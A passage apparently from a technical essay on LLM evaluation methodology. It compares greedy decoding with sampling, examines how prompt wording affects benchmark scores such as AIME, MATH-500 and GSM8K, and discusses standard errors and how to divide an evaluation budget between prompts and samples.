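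Lu and colleagues compared the modified rule with ordinary greedy decoding on five models and five classification and common-sense tasks, with three prompts per task. Of the 75 comparisons, the modified rule scored higher in 25, the same in 6 and lower in 44. These counts overstate the rule's performance, because they tried several values of $\alpha$ and reported the highest accuracy. The largest gain was for LLaMA2-13B-chat on RTE, a task with two possible answers, where accuracy rose from 37.6% to 53.1%, compared with about 50% for blind guessing. The largest loss, also on RTE, was for Flan-T5-11B, which fell from 85.6% to 75.1%.

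Lu and colleagues say the rule helps most when the prompt contains little information. With their barest prompt, which gave worked examples but no instruction, the rule won 11 comparisons, lost 11 and tied 3. That is better than its record with the other two prompts, but no better than greedy decoding.

The rule also penalizes more than prompt sensitivity. To estimate $s$, Lu and colleagues altered the text of the question but not the instruction, and some alterations changed or destroyed the question's meaning. One question about where to find magazines became "Where would you waste your Spanish". A good model should change its answer when the question changes, but the penalty discourages that too. The published comparison covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the rule's answers are steadier under rewording. The method also needs five runs of the model per question, which an evaluator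 could instead use on five different prompts.

### The best case for greedy decoding

Greedy decoding is most useful when an evaluator wants to compare prompts but can run each one only once. With sampling, some answers would differ between prompts just because the random draws differ. If a greedy answer changes, the cause must be the wording or numerical noise, and a deterministic mode can rule out the noise.

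Romanou and colleagues divide the variance in a model's scores into a part from question difficulty and a part from changes to the prompt. They ran each prompt once, so the prompt part includes any sampling noise, and they therefore treat it as an upper limit on the effect of wording. In most of their open models, this part was roughly half of the total variance. For Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature 0, sampling noise can't have added to the prompt part.

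Sampling noise can easily be larger than the effect of the prompt. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, measured how much of the variance in models' responses came from each source:

| Source of variance | Originality (%) | Fluency, or quantity of output (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.94 | 51.25 |
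| Prompt | 36.43 | 4.22 |
| Repeated responses from one model | 10.56 | 33.70 |

For fluency, differences between repeated responses to the same prompt accounted for eight times as much variance as the prompt did. Haase and colleagues warn that an evaluator who takes one sample per prompt may mistake this noise for an effect of the prompt. For originality, the prompt accounted for more than three times as much variance as repeated responses did, so removing sampling noise would leave most of the variation. Creative tasks have no single right answer, so the balance may differ in mathematics.

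A greedy comparison is also right for someone who plans to use the model with greedy decoding. Miller allows for this, advising against a lower temperature "unless the purpose is to study the model at the new temperature". A user who sees only the greedy answer loses a correct answer when a small change in probabilities flips a near-tie from the correct answer to a wrong one.

The effect of wording under greedy decoding is harder to interpret when an evaluator compares it with noise measured under sampling. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) makes this comparison for survey questions. It measures the effect of wording at temperature 0, over 30 prompts that combine three tones with ten persona descriptions, and measures sampling noise separately, with ten seeds and one fixed prompt. This keeps random draws out of the wording measurement, but the two variances belong to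 different decoding rules and don't add up to the total for either. When two answers to a survey question are nearly tied in probability, the greedy measurement could show a large effect of wording even though the average of many sampled answers would barely change.

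## What happens to prompt sensitivity when greedy decoding is used

Greedy decoding reduces prompt sensitivity on some tests and leaves it about the same on others. In the most direct comparison, ten open models answered the same questions under four phrasings of one instruction. On the easy word problems of GSM8K, the average gap between a model's best and worst phrasing was 2.6 points at temperature 1 and 1.0 point with greedy decoding. On the much harder AIME 2024, the gap fell only from 7.7 points to 6.7, and for three models it was larger with greedy decoding.

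### One instruction in four styles

*RCScore* (Jang, Ahn and Shin, 2025) made this comparison with ten ordinary instruction-tuned models of 3 to 72 billion parameters: three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, three of Meta's Llama 3 and four of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The tests were AIME 2024, MATH-500, GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond without its answer options.

The question stayed the same, and only the instruction after it changed:

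| Style | Start of the instruction |
|---|---|
| Declarative | "The problem should be solved step by step." |
| Interrogative | "Could you solve the problem step by step?" |
| Exclamative | "How important it is to solve the problem step by step!" |
| Imperative | "Solve the problem step by step." |

A second sentence in the same style then introduced a fixed answer format. All four versions use the same main verbs and mention the same steps and format, so this comes close to a pure change of wording. (A strict reader could object that the exclamative version never actually asks for anything.)

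Jang and colleagues ran every model under every style with two decoding rules and a limit of 2,048 new tokens. One rule was greedy decoding. They call the other "beam search" and give its settings as temperature 1.0, top-k 50 and top-p 0.9. That description fits several different procedures, so "the temperature-1 setting" is a safer name.

### The gap between the best and worst style

The headline result is a 16.7-point gap on AIME at temperature 1, where Qwen 2.5-72B scored 30.0% with the declarative instruction and 13.3% with the exclamative one, a difference of five problems out of 30. For greedy decoding, Jang and colleagues mention AIME gaps of 6.7 points, but in their full results the 3B, 7B and 32B versions of Qwen 2.5 each varied by 10 points.

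These are the average gaps over all ten models, calculated from the published scores, with the number of models whose gap was smaller, equal or larger under greedy decoding:

| Test | Gap at temperature 1 (points) | Gap with greedy decoding (points) | Smaller | Equal | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| MATH-500 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 2.4 | 2.1 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
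| GSM8K | 2.6 | 1.0 | 7 | 0 | 3 |

Only GSM8K shows a clear improvement, and most of it comes from three small models. Greedy decoding cut the gap from 6.6 points to 1.8 for Llama 3.2-3B, from 5.8 to 1.6 for Qwen 2.5-7B, and from 5.2 to 0.6 for Qwen 2.5-3B. For the other seven models, the average gap fell only from 1.2 points to 0.9.

For those three models, the improvement looks real. At temperature 1, Llama 3.2-3B scored 71.8% with the exclamative instruction and 76.4% to 78.4% with the others. With 1,319 questions, the standard deviation from random draws is at most 1.2 points for one run at this accuracy, so chance is unlikely to explain the 6.6-point gap between the highest and lowest scores. The exclamative instruction probably made the right answer less likely on many questions, but still more likely than any other answer. That would lower accuracy under sampling but not under greedy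 decoding, as in the earlier example of a clear favourite.

The models solve only about one in seven AIME problems, so they presumably have more near-ties there. The gaps between prompts on AIME are about the size that near-ties would produce. In the earlier example with six near-ties among 30 problems, the highest and lowest scores from four equally good prompts would differ by about 8 points on average.

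No instruction style was best in general. Averaged over the ten models, the greedy scores of the four styles are within 1.0 point of each other on AIME, 0.6 on GSM8K and 0.3 on the other two tests. But the choice of style can change which model ranks first. On AIME with greedy decoding, Gemma 3-27B leads under the interrogative instruction and Llama 3.3-70B under the imperative one.

### How much of the gap could be noise

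Jang and colleagues report no repeated runs of any prompt. If they sampled randomly at temperature 1, the gaps between styles at that setting reflect both style and sampling noise, and the noise alone can be large on a test of 30 problems.

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 4.8 points on AIME 2024 for a small reasoning model with one fixed prompt. The highest and lowest of four scores drawn from the same normal distribution differ by about 2.06 standard deviations on average, so four runs of that prompt would show an average gap of 9.9 points. This is larger than the 7.7-point gap that Jang and colleagues found between styles.

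Sampling noise makes the 16.7-point gap less impressive. If all ten models had that much noise, there would be a roughly 50% chance that at least one would show a gap this large even if style had no effect. The true chance is probably lower, because several of the models solve so few AIME problems that their scores can't vary as much. Still, the 16.7-point gap is the largest of ten noisy gaps on the smallest test, so it is weak evidence of how much wording matters.

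Under greedy decoding only numerical noise remains, which Yuan and colleagues measured for two of the same models across different processors and batch sizes. Multiplying their standard deviations in BF16 by 2.06 gives the gap to expect from four such runs:

| Model and test | Expected gap from numerical noise (points) | Greedy gap between styles (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 3.5 | 10.0 |
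| Llama 3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

On AIME, wording seems to affect scores more than rounding does, although the difference is only one or two problems. On MATH-500, a change of style moved these two models' scores about as much as a change of hardware would. A more natural explanation for this than rounding causing the style gaps is that near-ties flip under almost any disturbance, including rounding or a new sentence type. If Jang and colleagues ran all four styles on one machine in the same way, rounding is a weaker explanation still, because their results contain less numerical noise than the table suggests.

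### What the "beam search" setting probably was

In both the preprint and the conference version, Jang and colleagues do not state a beam width or say whether sampling was switched on, so they could have used plain sampling, beam search with sampling, or ordinary beam search with the temperature ignored.

The scores suggest that the supposed beam search of Jang and colleagues was plain sampling. It scored below greedy decoding for seven of their ten models, with one tie, whereas ordinary beam search beat greedy decoding on GSM8K for 16 of the 19 models that Shi and colleagues tested. Jang and colleagues also suggest that "some sampling diversity can be beneficial" where the temperature-1 setting did better, which would make no sense for a search without random draws.

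If this is right, the study compares greedy decoding with sampling and doesn't show how wording affects beam search. The noise calculation above then applies. If the setting was ordinary beam search, its results contain no sampling noise, and the 16.7-point gap is much stronger evidence of prompt sensitivity.

The average scores partly hide how well greedy decoding did, because of one model:

| Models and decoding rule | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) | GSM8K (%) |
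|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten, temperature 1 | 14.5 | 62.1 | 4.5 | 87.9 |
| All ten, greedy | 15.0 | 61.1 | 4.4 | 88.8 |
| Without Gemma 3-12B, temperature 1 | 13.6 | 60.9 | 4.4 | 87.4 |
| Without Gemma 3-12B, greedy | 16.3 | 62.0 | 4.3 | 88.6 |

Greedy decoding lowered Gemma 3-12B's score from 72.1% to 52.6% on MATH-500 and from 22.5% to 3.3% on AIME. Its MATH-500 score was then 13 points below that of the smaller Gemma 3-4B, and Jang and colleagues offer no explanation. On GSM8K, where solutions are short, the 12B model lost only 1.7 points. Repetitive loops in longer solutions would produce this pattern, but a faulty run might too.

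Gemma 3-12B also shows that a model can seem insensitive to prompt style because it solves so few problems. With greedy decoding, it solved one AIME problem under each style, so its gap is zero. Excluding Gemma 3-12B, the average AIME gap is 8.1 points at temperature 1 and 7.4 points with greedy decoding.

### An index that grows as accuracy falls

To compare models and tests, Jang and colleagues combine two measures of spread into a Style Sensitivity Index:

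$$\text{SSI} = 5\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\mu} + 0.05\cdot(\max - \min)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean accuracy over the four styles, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and the last term is the gap, all in percentage points. The multipliers 5 and 0.05 have no derivation.

The first term of the index divides by mean accuracy, so a weak model gets a high index from small changes in accuracy. At temperature 1, Llama 3.2-3B solved 1, 0, 2 and 3 AIME problems under the four styles. Its mean accuracy is 5%, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points and a gap of 10 points, so its index is 3.73 + 0.50 = 4.23, the highest in the study. A model with the same spread around a mean of 50% would get 0.87.

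The published index values don't always follow the formula. At temperature 1, Gemma 3-4B and Llama 3.1-8B have the same four AIME scores in a different order, but their published values are 2.11 and 2.39. Recalculating from the scores gives 2.10 for both. These are the recalculated values for all ten models on AIME, which differ from the published ones by up to 0.4:

| Model | Gap at temperature 1 (points) | Gap with greedy decoding (points) | Index at temperature 1 | Index with greedy decoding |
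|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 6.7 | 6.7 | 2.10 | 1.61 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 3.3 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 13.3 | 6.7 | 1.56 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 10.0 | 3.3 | 4.23 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 6.7 | 6.7 | 2.10 | 2.18 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 6.7 | 6.7 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 3.3 | 10.0 | 1.90 | 2.74 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 6.7 | 10.0 | 1.57 | 1.65 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 3.3 | 10.0 | 0.72 | 1.73 |
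| Qwen 2.5-72B | 16.7 | 6.7 | 2.16 | 1.00 |

The index rises under greedy decoding for four models: Llama 3.1-8B and the three smaller Qwen models. Jang and colleagues count three, leaving out Qwen 2.5-7B, but their published values for it also rise, from 1.49 to 1.54.

With greedy decoding, the average index on AIME falls from 1.77 to 1.34, but Llama 3.2-3B accounts for more than three quarters of the fall. The average for the other nine models falls only from 1.49 to 1.39.

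Low accuracy also distorts the comparison between tests. Jang and colleagues rank GPQA-Diamond as the second most sensitive, with an average index of about 1.0 under either decoding rule, compared with 0.18 for MATH-500. Yet style moved the greedy scores less on GPQA-Diamond (2.1 points) than on MATH-500 (2.7 points).

Without answer options, no model reached 10% on GPQA-Diamond under any style, and scores this close to zero can't show much about the effects of wording or decoding. The average greedy score of 4.4% is about nine correct answers out of 198, and the average gap is about four questions. Removing the options prevents lucky guesses, but the scoring method then has to recognise a correct scientific answer in free text.

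### Whether the answers themselves look alike

Jang and colleagues also compared the texts, with a score that gives the study its name. RCScore rates the similarity of two answers from 0 to 1 and is the average of three parts:

- Structurality pairs up sentences with similar meanings and compares their grammar. It divides the number of grammatical patterns that both sentences contain by the number that either contains.
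- Lexicality compares the words. Half of it depends on how much distinctive vocabulary the answers share, and half on the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order.
- Coherence divides the answers into chunks, matches them by meaning, and checks whether matching chunks come in the same order and at the same places.

The formula for coherence is

$$C = \frac{O + P + N + M}{4}\cdot M^2$$

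where $O$ measures agreement in order, $P$ in position and $N$ in continuity, and $M$ is the similarity in meaning of the matched chunks. The factor $M^2$ keeps the score low when two answers share a layout but not their content. With perfect order, position and continuity, an $M$ of 0.9 gives a coherence of 0.79, and an $M$ of 0.7 gives only 0.45.

For each problem, Jang and colleagues averaged the score over the six possible pairs of styles. The result was higher with greedy decoding in all 40 combinations of model and test. The average rose from 0.37 to 0.48 on AIME and from 0.43 to 0.56 on MATH-500.

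They conclude that deterministic decoding gives more stable answers. The texts do vary less, but the comparison can't show that they are less sensitive to style, because two sampled answers to the same prompt would also differ. Separating the two effects would require comparing how similar answers are within a style and between styles. For greedy decoding, the similarity within a style is close to 1, because the same prompt gives the same text apart from rounding differences. The average of 0.48 between styles therefore shows that changing the sentence type alters much of the solution.

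In examples that Jang and colleagues wrote to illustrate the scale, a paragraph about topology scored 0.40 against one about the analysis of algorithms, so a score of 0.48 should not be read as "48% the same". They also acknowledge that nobody has checked the score against human judgments.

They also propose similarity as a sign of accuracy, because the two had a correlation of 0.73 over the 40 combinations with greedy decoding. Much of this correlation comes from mixing easy and hard tests. Accuracy is high and answers are similar on GSM8K, while accuracy is low and answers are less similar on AIME and GPQA-Diamond. Within a single test, the correlation across the ten models is 0.13 on AIME, 0.28 on GSM8K, 0.42 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.63 on MATH-500. Ten models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but similarity is a poor guide to which model is better at AIME.

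### Five system prompts at temperature 0

A second test of wording under greedy decoding comes from a study of whether models have moments of insight while reasoning. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics with reinforcement learning. To check that their results didn't hinge on one phrasing, they paraphrased the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the question, in five ways. They then ran each version on MATH-500 problems at temperature 0 at four stages of training:

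| Stage | Mean accuracy (%) | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.8 | 30.8 | 33.2 | 2.4 |
| Step 500 | 38.8 | 36.6 | 40.0 | 3.4 |
| Step 1,000 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 39.8 | 3.0 |
| End of training | 40.2 | 39.5 | 41.4 | 1.9 |

These gaps are close to the average of 2.7 points that Jang and colleagues found on the same benchmark when varying a different part of the prompt with different models. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro call the changes modest, and they are modest compared with the total gain of 8.4 points from training.

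The differences between prompts are large compared with the difference between two neighbouring stages. The mean fell by 0.5 points between steps 500 and 1,000, but an evaluator who used a different one of the five prompts at each step could have reported anything from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 3.2.

The test had no sampled runs for comparison, so it can't show whether greedy decoding made the gaps larger or smaller. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also randomised the order of the problems. If the software processed the problems in batches, the batches differed between prompts, and some of the gap may be numerical noise.

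### Models that choose several tokens at once

Diffusion language models can choose several tokens in one step, so researchers can use them to see how prompt wording affects a deterministic rule that chooses tokens this way.

A diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks. At each step it predicts a token for every blank, and the decoding rule determines which predictions to keep. The simplest rule keeps only the most probable prediction, so an answer of 128 tokens takes 128 steps. Faster rules keep several, such as a fixed number of the most probable predictions or every prediction whose probability exceeds a threshold. None of these rules requires random sampling.

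Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evaluation Inconsistency in Diffusion Large Language Models*, tested these rules on GSM8K with LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion model. They ran everything on a single graphics processor with one request at a time, and reruns of a prompt gave identical results. They used eight prompts that differed only in individual words or characters, and included an ordinary model, Qwen3-8B, for comparison:

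| Model and decoding rule | Mean accuracy (%) | Gap over eight prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one token at a time | 91.7 | 0.9 |
| LLaDA, one token at a time | 77.6 | 1.1 |
| LLaDA, every token above 0.9 | 77.6 | 1.4 |
| LLaDA, every token above 0.8 | 76.8 | 1.4 |
| LLaDA, two tokens at a time | 74.3 | 3.2 |
| LLaDA, four tokens at a time | 66.0 | 3.8 |

Choosing two or four tokens at once roughly triples the gap, because the model's prediction for each blank doesn't take into account the tokens chosen for the others in the same step. For example, if an answer could contain either "New York" or "Los Angeles", a rule that fills both blanks at once can produce "New Angeles". Filling one blank first would have settled the other. The threshold rules avoid most such conflicts because they keep extra tokens only when the model already gives them a fairly high probability.

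Prompt wording can also change the order in which the model fills the blanks. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, two nearly identical prompts led the model to fill different positions at the first step, although the answers had the same tokens up to position 20.

Zhang and colleagues write that the ordinary model varies substantially less than diffusion models. This is true for decoding rules that choose several tokens at once. When the rule chooses one token at a time, the two gaps are almost equal, and Qwen3-8B has an advantage because a model that gets 92% of questions right has fewer uncertain questions whose answers could change.

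The effects of very small wording changes are also hard to distinguish from those of a hardware change. When LLaDA decoded one token at a time, switching to another type of GPU changed its score on a single prompt by up to 1.6 points, more than the 1.1-point gap between prompts. The best evidence that wording still matters comes from FP32 runs with the 0.8 threshold, in which two types of GPU gave identical scores for every prompt, but the scores for the eight prompts still differed by 0.9 points.

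Stronger rewording made the decoding rule almost irrelevant. For another set of eight prompts, Zhang and colleagues kept the meaning and the answer format but varied the vocabulary and style more freely:

| Decoding rule for LLaDA | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | 68.2 | 78.5 | 10.3 |
| Every token above 0.9 | 67.9 | 78.5 | 10.6 |
| Every token above 0.8 | 67.6 | 77.8 | 10.2 |
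| Every token above 0.7 | 66.6 | 76.0 | 9.4 |
| Every token above 0.6 | 62.5 | 74.0 | 11.5 |

Under all five rules, one prompt came last and another came first or tied for first. Near-ties that flip at random wouldn't produce such a consistent ranking, so some of these prompts do lead the model to give better, or at least more complete, answers. Answers were limited to 128 tokens, and when Zhang and colleagues raised the limit towards 512 in a separate test, accuracy kept rising for most prompts. Prompts that lead to longer solutions may therefore have lost points because the solutions didn't fit.

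### Crossing prompts with temperatures

The cleanest way to measure how decoding affects prompt sensitivity is to run every prompt several times at every temperature. Studies from 2026 have run parts of this experiment.

*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) tests four prompts at six temperatures from 0.7 to 1.3, on a task in which a language model proposes programs that might explain a set of examples. No prompt was best for every model. Across all combinations of prompt and temperature, accuracy varied by 18 points for Ministral-8B, which got worse above a temperature of 1.1, and by 15 points for Llama 3.2-3B, which did worst with the shortest prompt. For the other models it varied by 7 to 12 points. Each combination was tested on only about 100 problems, so the paper treats differences of a few points as sampling noise. The experiment doesn't include temperature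 0, which is greedy decoding, and the prompts differ in how strongly they ask for competing explanations, not only in wording.

*Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) compares a plain prompt with a chain-of-thought prompt on 39 olympiad problems at four temperatures, including 0, with one response per problem in each setting. Across all settings, 49 of 156 answers were correct at temperature 0, 50 at both 0.4 and 0.7, and 46 at 1.0. The paper concludes that moderate temperatures are best, but they beat greedy decoding by only one correct answer.

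Its two prompts also differ in how much reasoning is requested, so they are not variants of one prompt under the definition in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*.

These results don't establish how greedy decoding affects prompt sensitivity in reasoning models. The ten models in the RCScore comparison write fairly short solutions, while many open reasoning models fall into loops under greedy decoding. A small change of wording could then determine whether a model finishes its answer, which would make the greedy score more sensitive to the prompt. A token limit of 2,048 would also cut off many reasoning models before they answered.

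*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) has the most complete design. Two recent open models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B with reasoning switched off, judged 40 pairs of answers under 48 prompts. Each prompt ran four times on every pair, in both answer orders and at temperatures of 1, 0.2 and 0, totaling 46,080 calls per model. The repeats let an evaluator estimate the variation between calls separately from the variation between prompts at each temperature, which isn't possible with the RCScore data. The same design would work for mathematics. Running four styles on AIME at two temperatures with four repeats would take only 960 answers per model.

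## How many prompts and samples a reported score needs

The number of prompts and samples a score needs depends on what it should estimate. A single run can be enough to measure accuracy on one fixed prompt with greedy decoding. Adding prompts usually helps more than sampling the same prompt again when the goal is to estimate a model's typical accuracy over reasonable prompts. Adding prompts or samples does not remove the standard error from having few questions, which is about 7 points on a 30-question test at 20% accuracy.

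### What the score should estimate

"The model scores 29% on AIME 2024" could mean several things, and each calls for a different experiment:

| Aim | What to run |
|---|---|
| Accuracy with one fixed prompt and greedy decoding | That prompt once, with greedy decoding |
| Accuracy with one fixed prompt at temperature 0.6 | That prompt, with many samples at 0.6 |
| Typical accuracy over reasonable prompts | Several prompts, with the decoding rule that users will have |
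| Best accuracy after tuning | A search for the best prompt on some questions, then a test on others |

The decoding rule is part of the aim in every row, because adding prompts doesn't remove its effect on the score.

An evaluator must also decide which prompts count as reasonable, preferably before seeing any scores. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing requires all variants to keep the same task, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring. One of five prompts for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, broke this rule because it didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off at the token limit. Wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score without that prompt, and would account for 70% if the prompt were included and the cut-off responses marked wrong.

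A score also depends on which questions are in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only those questions, from generalized accuracy, which covers all similar questions. Error bars for generalized accuracy are wider because they include the variation expected from using a different set of questions. In NIST's tests of 22 models, some pairs could differ reliably in accuracy on the GPQA-Diamond questions but not in generalized accuracy.

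### The error from the choice of questions

With one answer per question, the standard error of an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent questions is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score on an unlimited supply of similar questions. The two scores are within 1.96 standard errors of each other about 95% of the time, though this is only approximate for 30 questions.

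| Test | Questions | Accuracy (%) | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20 | 7.3 | ±14.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 50 | 3.6 | ±7.0 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 70 | 2.0 | ±4.0 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 90 | 0.8 | ±1.6 |

With greedy decoding and exact arithmetic, all of this error comes from the choice of questions. With sampling, part of it comes from random draws, and sampling more answers per question reduces only that part.

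Extra samples may reduce the error in a benchmark score only slightly. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scored 28.7% on AIME 2024, which implies a standard error of 8.3 points for one run. The standard deviation between runs was 4.8 points, and subtracting the variances leaves a standard error of about 6.7 points from the choice of questions. Averaging 64 runs cuts the sampling part to 0.6 points but lowers the total only from 8.3 to 6.7.

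A common mistake is to treat repeated answers to the same problem as independent, which makes such scores look far more precise than they are. With 64 answers to each of 30 problems, putting $n = 1{,}920$ into the formula gives a standard error of 1.0 point. Miller instead recommends averaging the answers to each problem first and calculating the standard error from those averages.

Related questions need a similar correction. MGSM, for example, contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Miller found that allowing for such groups raised the standard error on MGSM from 0.86 to 1.62 points and tripled it on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. Several wordings of one question also form a group, so an evaluator shouldn't count them as separate questions.

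### Dividing a budget between prompts and samples

Messing gives a formula for the variance of an average score. For a single model at a fixed temperature, with an answer key instead of a judge, it simplifies to

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_{qp}^2}{NV} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{NVR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $V$ the number of prompts, and $R$ the number of samples for each question-prompt pair. The four variances come from differences between questions, differences between prompts, prompts that help on some questions and hurt on others, and random sampling. Prompt variance shrinks only as $V$ grows. Sampling variance shrinks as the product $VR$ grows, so a sample with a new prompt reduces it as much as another sample with an existing prompt.

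Suppose an evaluator can afford 64 answers to each AIME problem. Let the standard deviation between runs of one prompt be 4.8 points, as above, and assume that true accuracy on these 30 problems has a standard deviation of 2 points between prompts. These are the standard errors, in points, for typical accuracy over prompts:

| Split | From prompts | From sampling | Both | Both, plus choice of questions |
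|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 64 samples | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 7.0 |
| 8 prompts, 8 samples each | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 6.8 |

Both designs use 1,920 answers. Spreading them over eight prompts more than halves the error on these particular problems but hardly changes the error for AIME-like problems in general. Using 64 prompts with one sample each would lower the error on these particular problems further, from 0.9 to about 0.65.

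The first design is better for someone who cares about one specific prompt. It measures that prompt's accuracy with an error of 0.6 points, compared with 1.7 points in the second design, where the prompt gets eight samples.

Messing compared ways of allocating a fixed budget on up to 200 MMLU questions. Asking each question three times with one prompt gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as adding questions first and then prompts. Asking each question once did well until the questions ran out, and then its error stopped falling. Adding prompts after that point eventually brought the error down to about half that level.

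Repeats can add very little when other sources of variation dominate. Didenko and colleagues cite a model fitted by Žatuchin in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365, where 1 is perfect.

The right split between prompts and samples depends on the model and the test, so it makes sense to measure the variances in a small pilot. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains the method for language models that rate the writing of language learners. The evaluator runs every combination of a few prompts and repeats, estimates each variance, and calculates the error of larger designs before running them. For example, if the standard deviation across prompts is 2 points, reducing the prompt error to 0.5 points takes 16 prompts, but if it is 0.5 points, one prompt is enough.

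The pilot needs repeated runs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs per combination because a single run can't separate random noise from real interactions. A greedy pilot needs repeats too, because one run per prompt can't show how much of the spread is numerical noise.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, an evaluator can compare them question by question. This removes much of the error from question choice, because a hard set of questions lowers both scores. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

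$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B\,\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the models' scores on individual questions. The more the models agree about which questions are hard, the smaller the error.

Suppose model A gets 107 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions right and model B gets 93, a difference of 7.1 points. Treating the scores as independent gives a margin of error of ±9.8 points on that difference, so B could be the better model. Suppose also that both models are right on 77 questions and both are wrong on 75. They differ on the other 46, where A is right on 30 and B on 16. Comparing the models question by question reduces the margin to ±6.7 points, and A's lead is just large enough to be unlikely by chance. With several samples or prompts, the evaluator averages each model's scores on each question before taking the difference.

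Pairing by prompt helps less. Prompt effects cancel only if a wording that suits one model also suits the other, and Sclar and colleagues found that this happened barely more often than expected by chance. If the effects are unrelated, the smallest reliable difference between two models is $1.96\sqrt{2}$ times each model's standard error. On the 30 problems in the AIME example, that is 5.8 points with one prompt and 2.6 with eight.

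Under Miller's formulas, a benchmark needs about 969 questions to detect a true difference of 3 points between two models 80% of the time. This assumes no sampling noise, question scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores. With the same spread and correlation but only 198 questions, going from one sample per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With 30 questions, the smallest detectable difference is still about 17 points at 64 samples per question, so a test like AIME can't establish small differences in general ability.

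### Estimating many prompts cheaply

Running 100 prompts on every question is expensive. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, offer a way to run only a small share of the combinations and estimate the rest. Their method, PromptEval, borrows a model from educational testing, where students differ in ability and questions in difficulty. Here the prompts take the place of the students:

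$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(\theta_i - \beta_j)\big)}$$

Each prompt $i$ has a quality $\theta_i$, and each question $j$ has a difficulty $\beta_j$. A prompt of quality 0.5 has a 73% chance of producing a correct answer to a question of difficulty −0.5. For the same question, a prompt of quality 0.1 has a 65% chance.

Take 100 prompts and 500 questions, which make 50,000 combinations. With a budget of 1,000 answers, PromptEval works as follows:

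1. Choose combinations so that each prompt gets 10 questions and each question gets 2 prompts.
2. Run them and mark the answers.
3. Fit the qualities and difficulties to the marks, which takes a laptop a few seconds.
4. For each prompt, add up the observed marks and the predicted chances for the other 490 questions, and divide by 500.
5. Sort the 100 estimated scores to find the median and other percentiles.

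At 70% accuracy, a prompt's score based on ten questions alone would have a standard error of about 14 points. The fit reduces this error by adjusting for whether the prompt happened to get easy or hard questions. On MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues accurately estimated the percentiles for 100 prompts with the compute of two ordinary single-prompt runs.

They suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert at writing prompts could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what an inexperienced user might get. These percentiles are more informative than a range, which widens as the evaluator adds prompts.

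The formula assumes that a better prompt helps on every question, but Sadrieh found that a wording often helps on one question and hurts on another. Errors in individual predictions may still partly cancel in a prompt's total score, but the method is poorly suited to finding which answers change. It also describes only the prompts in the pool, so 100 similar prompts would give a misleadingly narrow spread of scores.

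### How reported gains held up

Hochlehnert and colleagues found that, across nine small reasoning models, changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved average accuracy by up to 15 points. Changing top-p moved it by up to 8 points, as did changing the computer cluster. They put the standard deviation between seeds at 5 to 15 points, which seems too high, since no standard deviation in their main results exceeds 9.

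They then retested models whose developers had reported gains from reinforcement learning, using the same software for all of them and ten seeds for each AIME test. The table shows the gains over the starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, in points. The standard errors, calculated from the published standard deviations, cover only the variation between seeds:

| Model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Standard error | Gain on AIME 2025 | Standard error |
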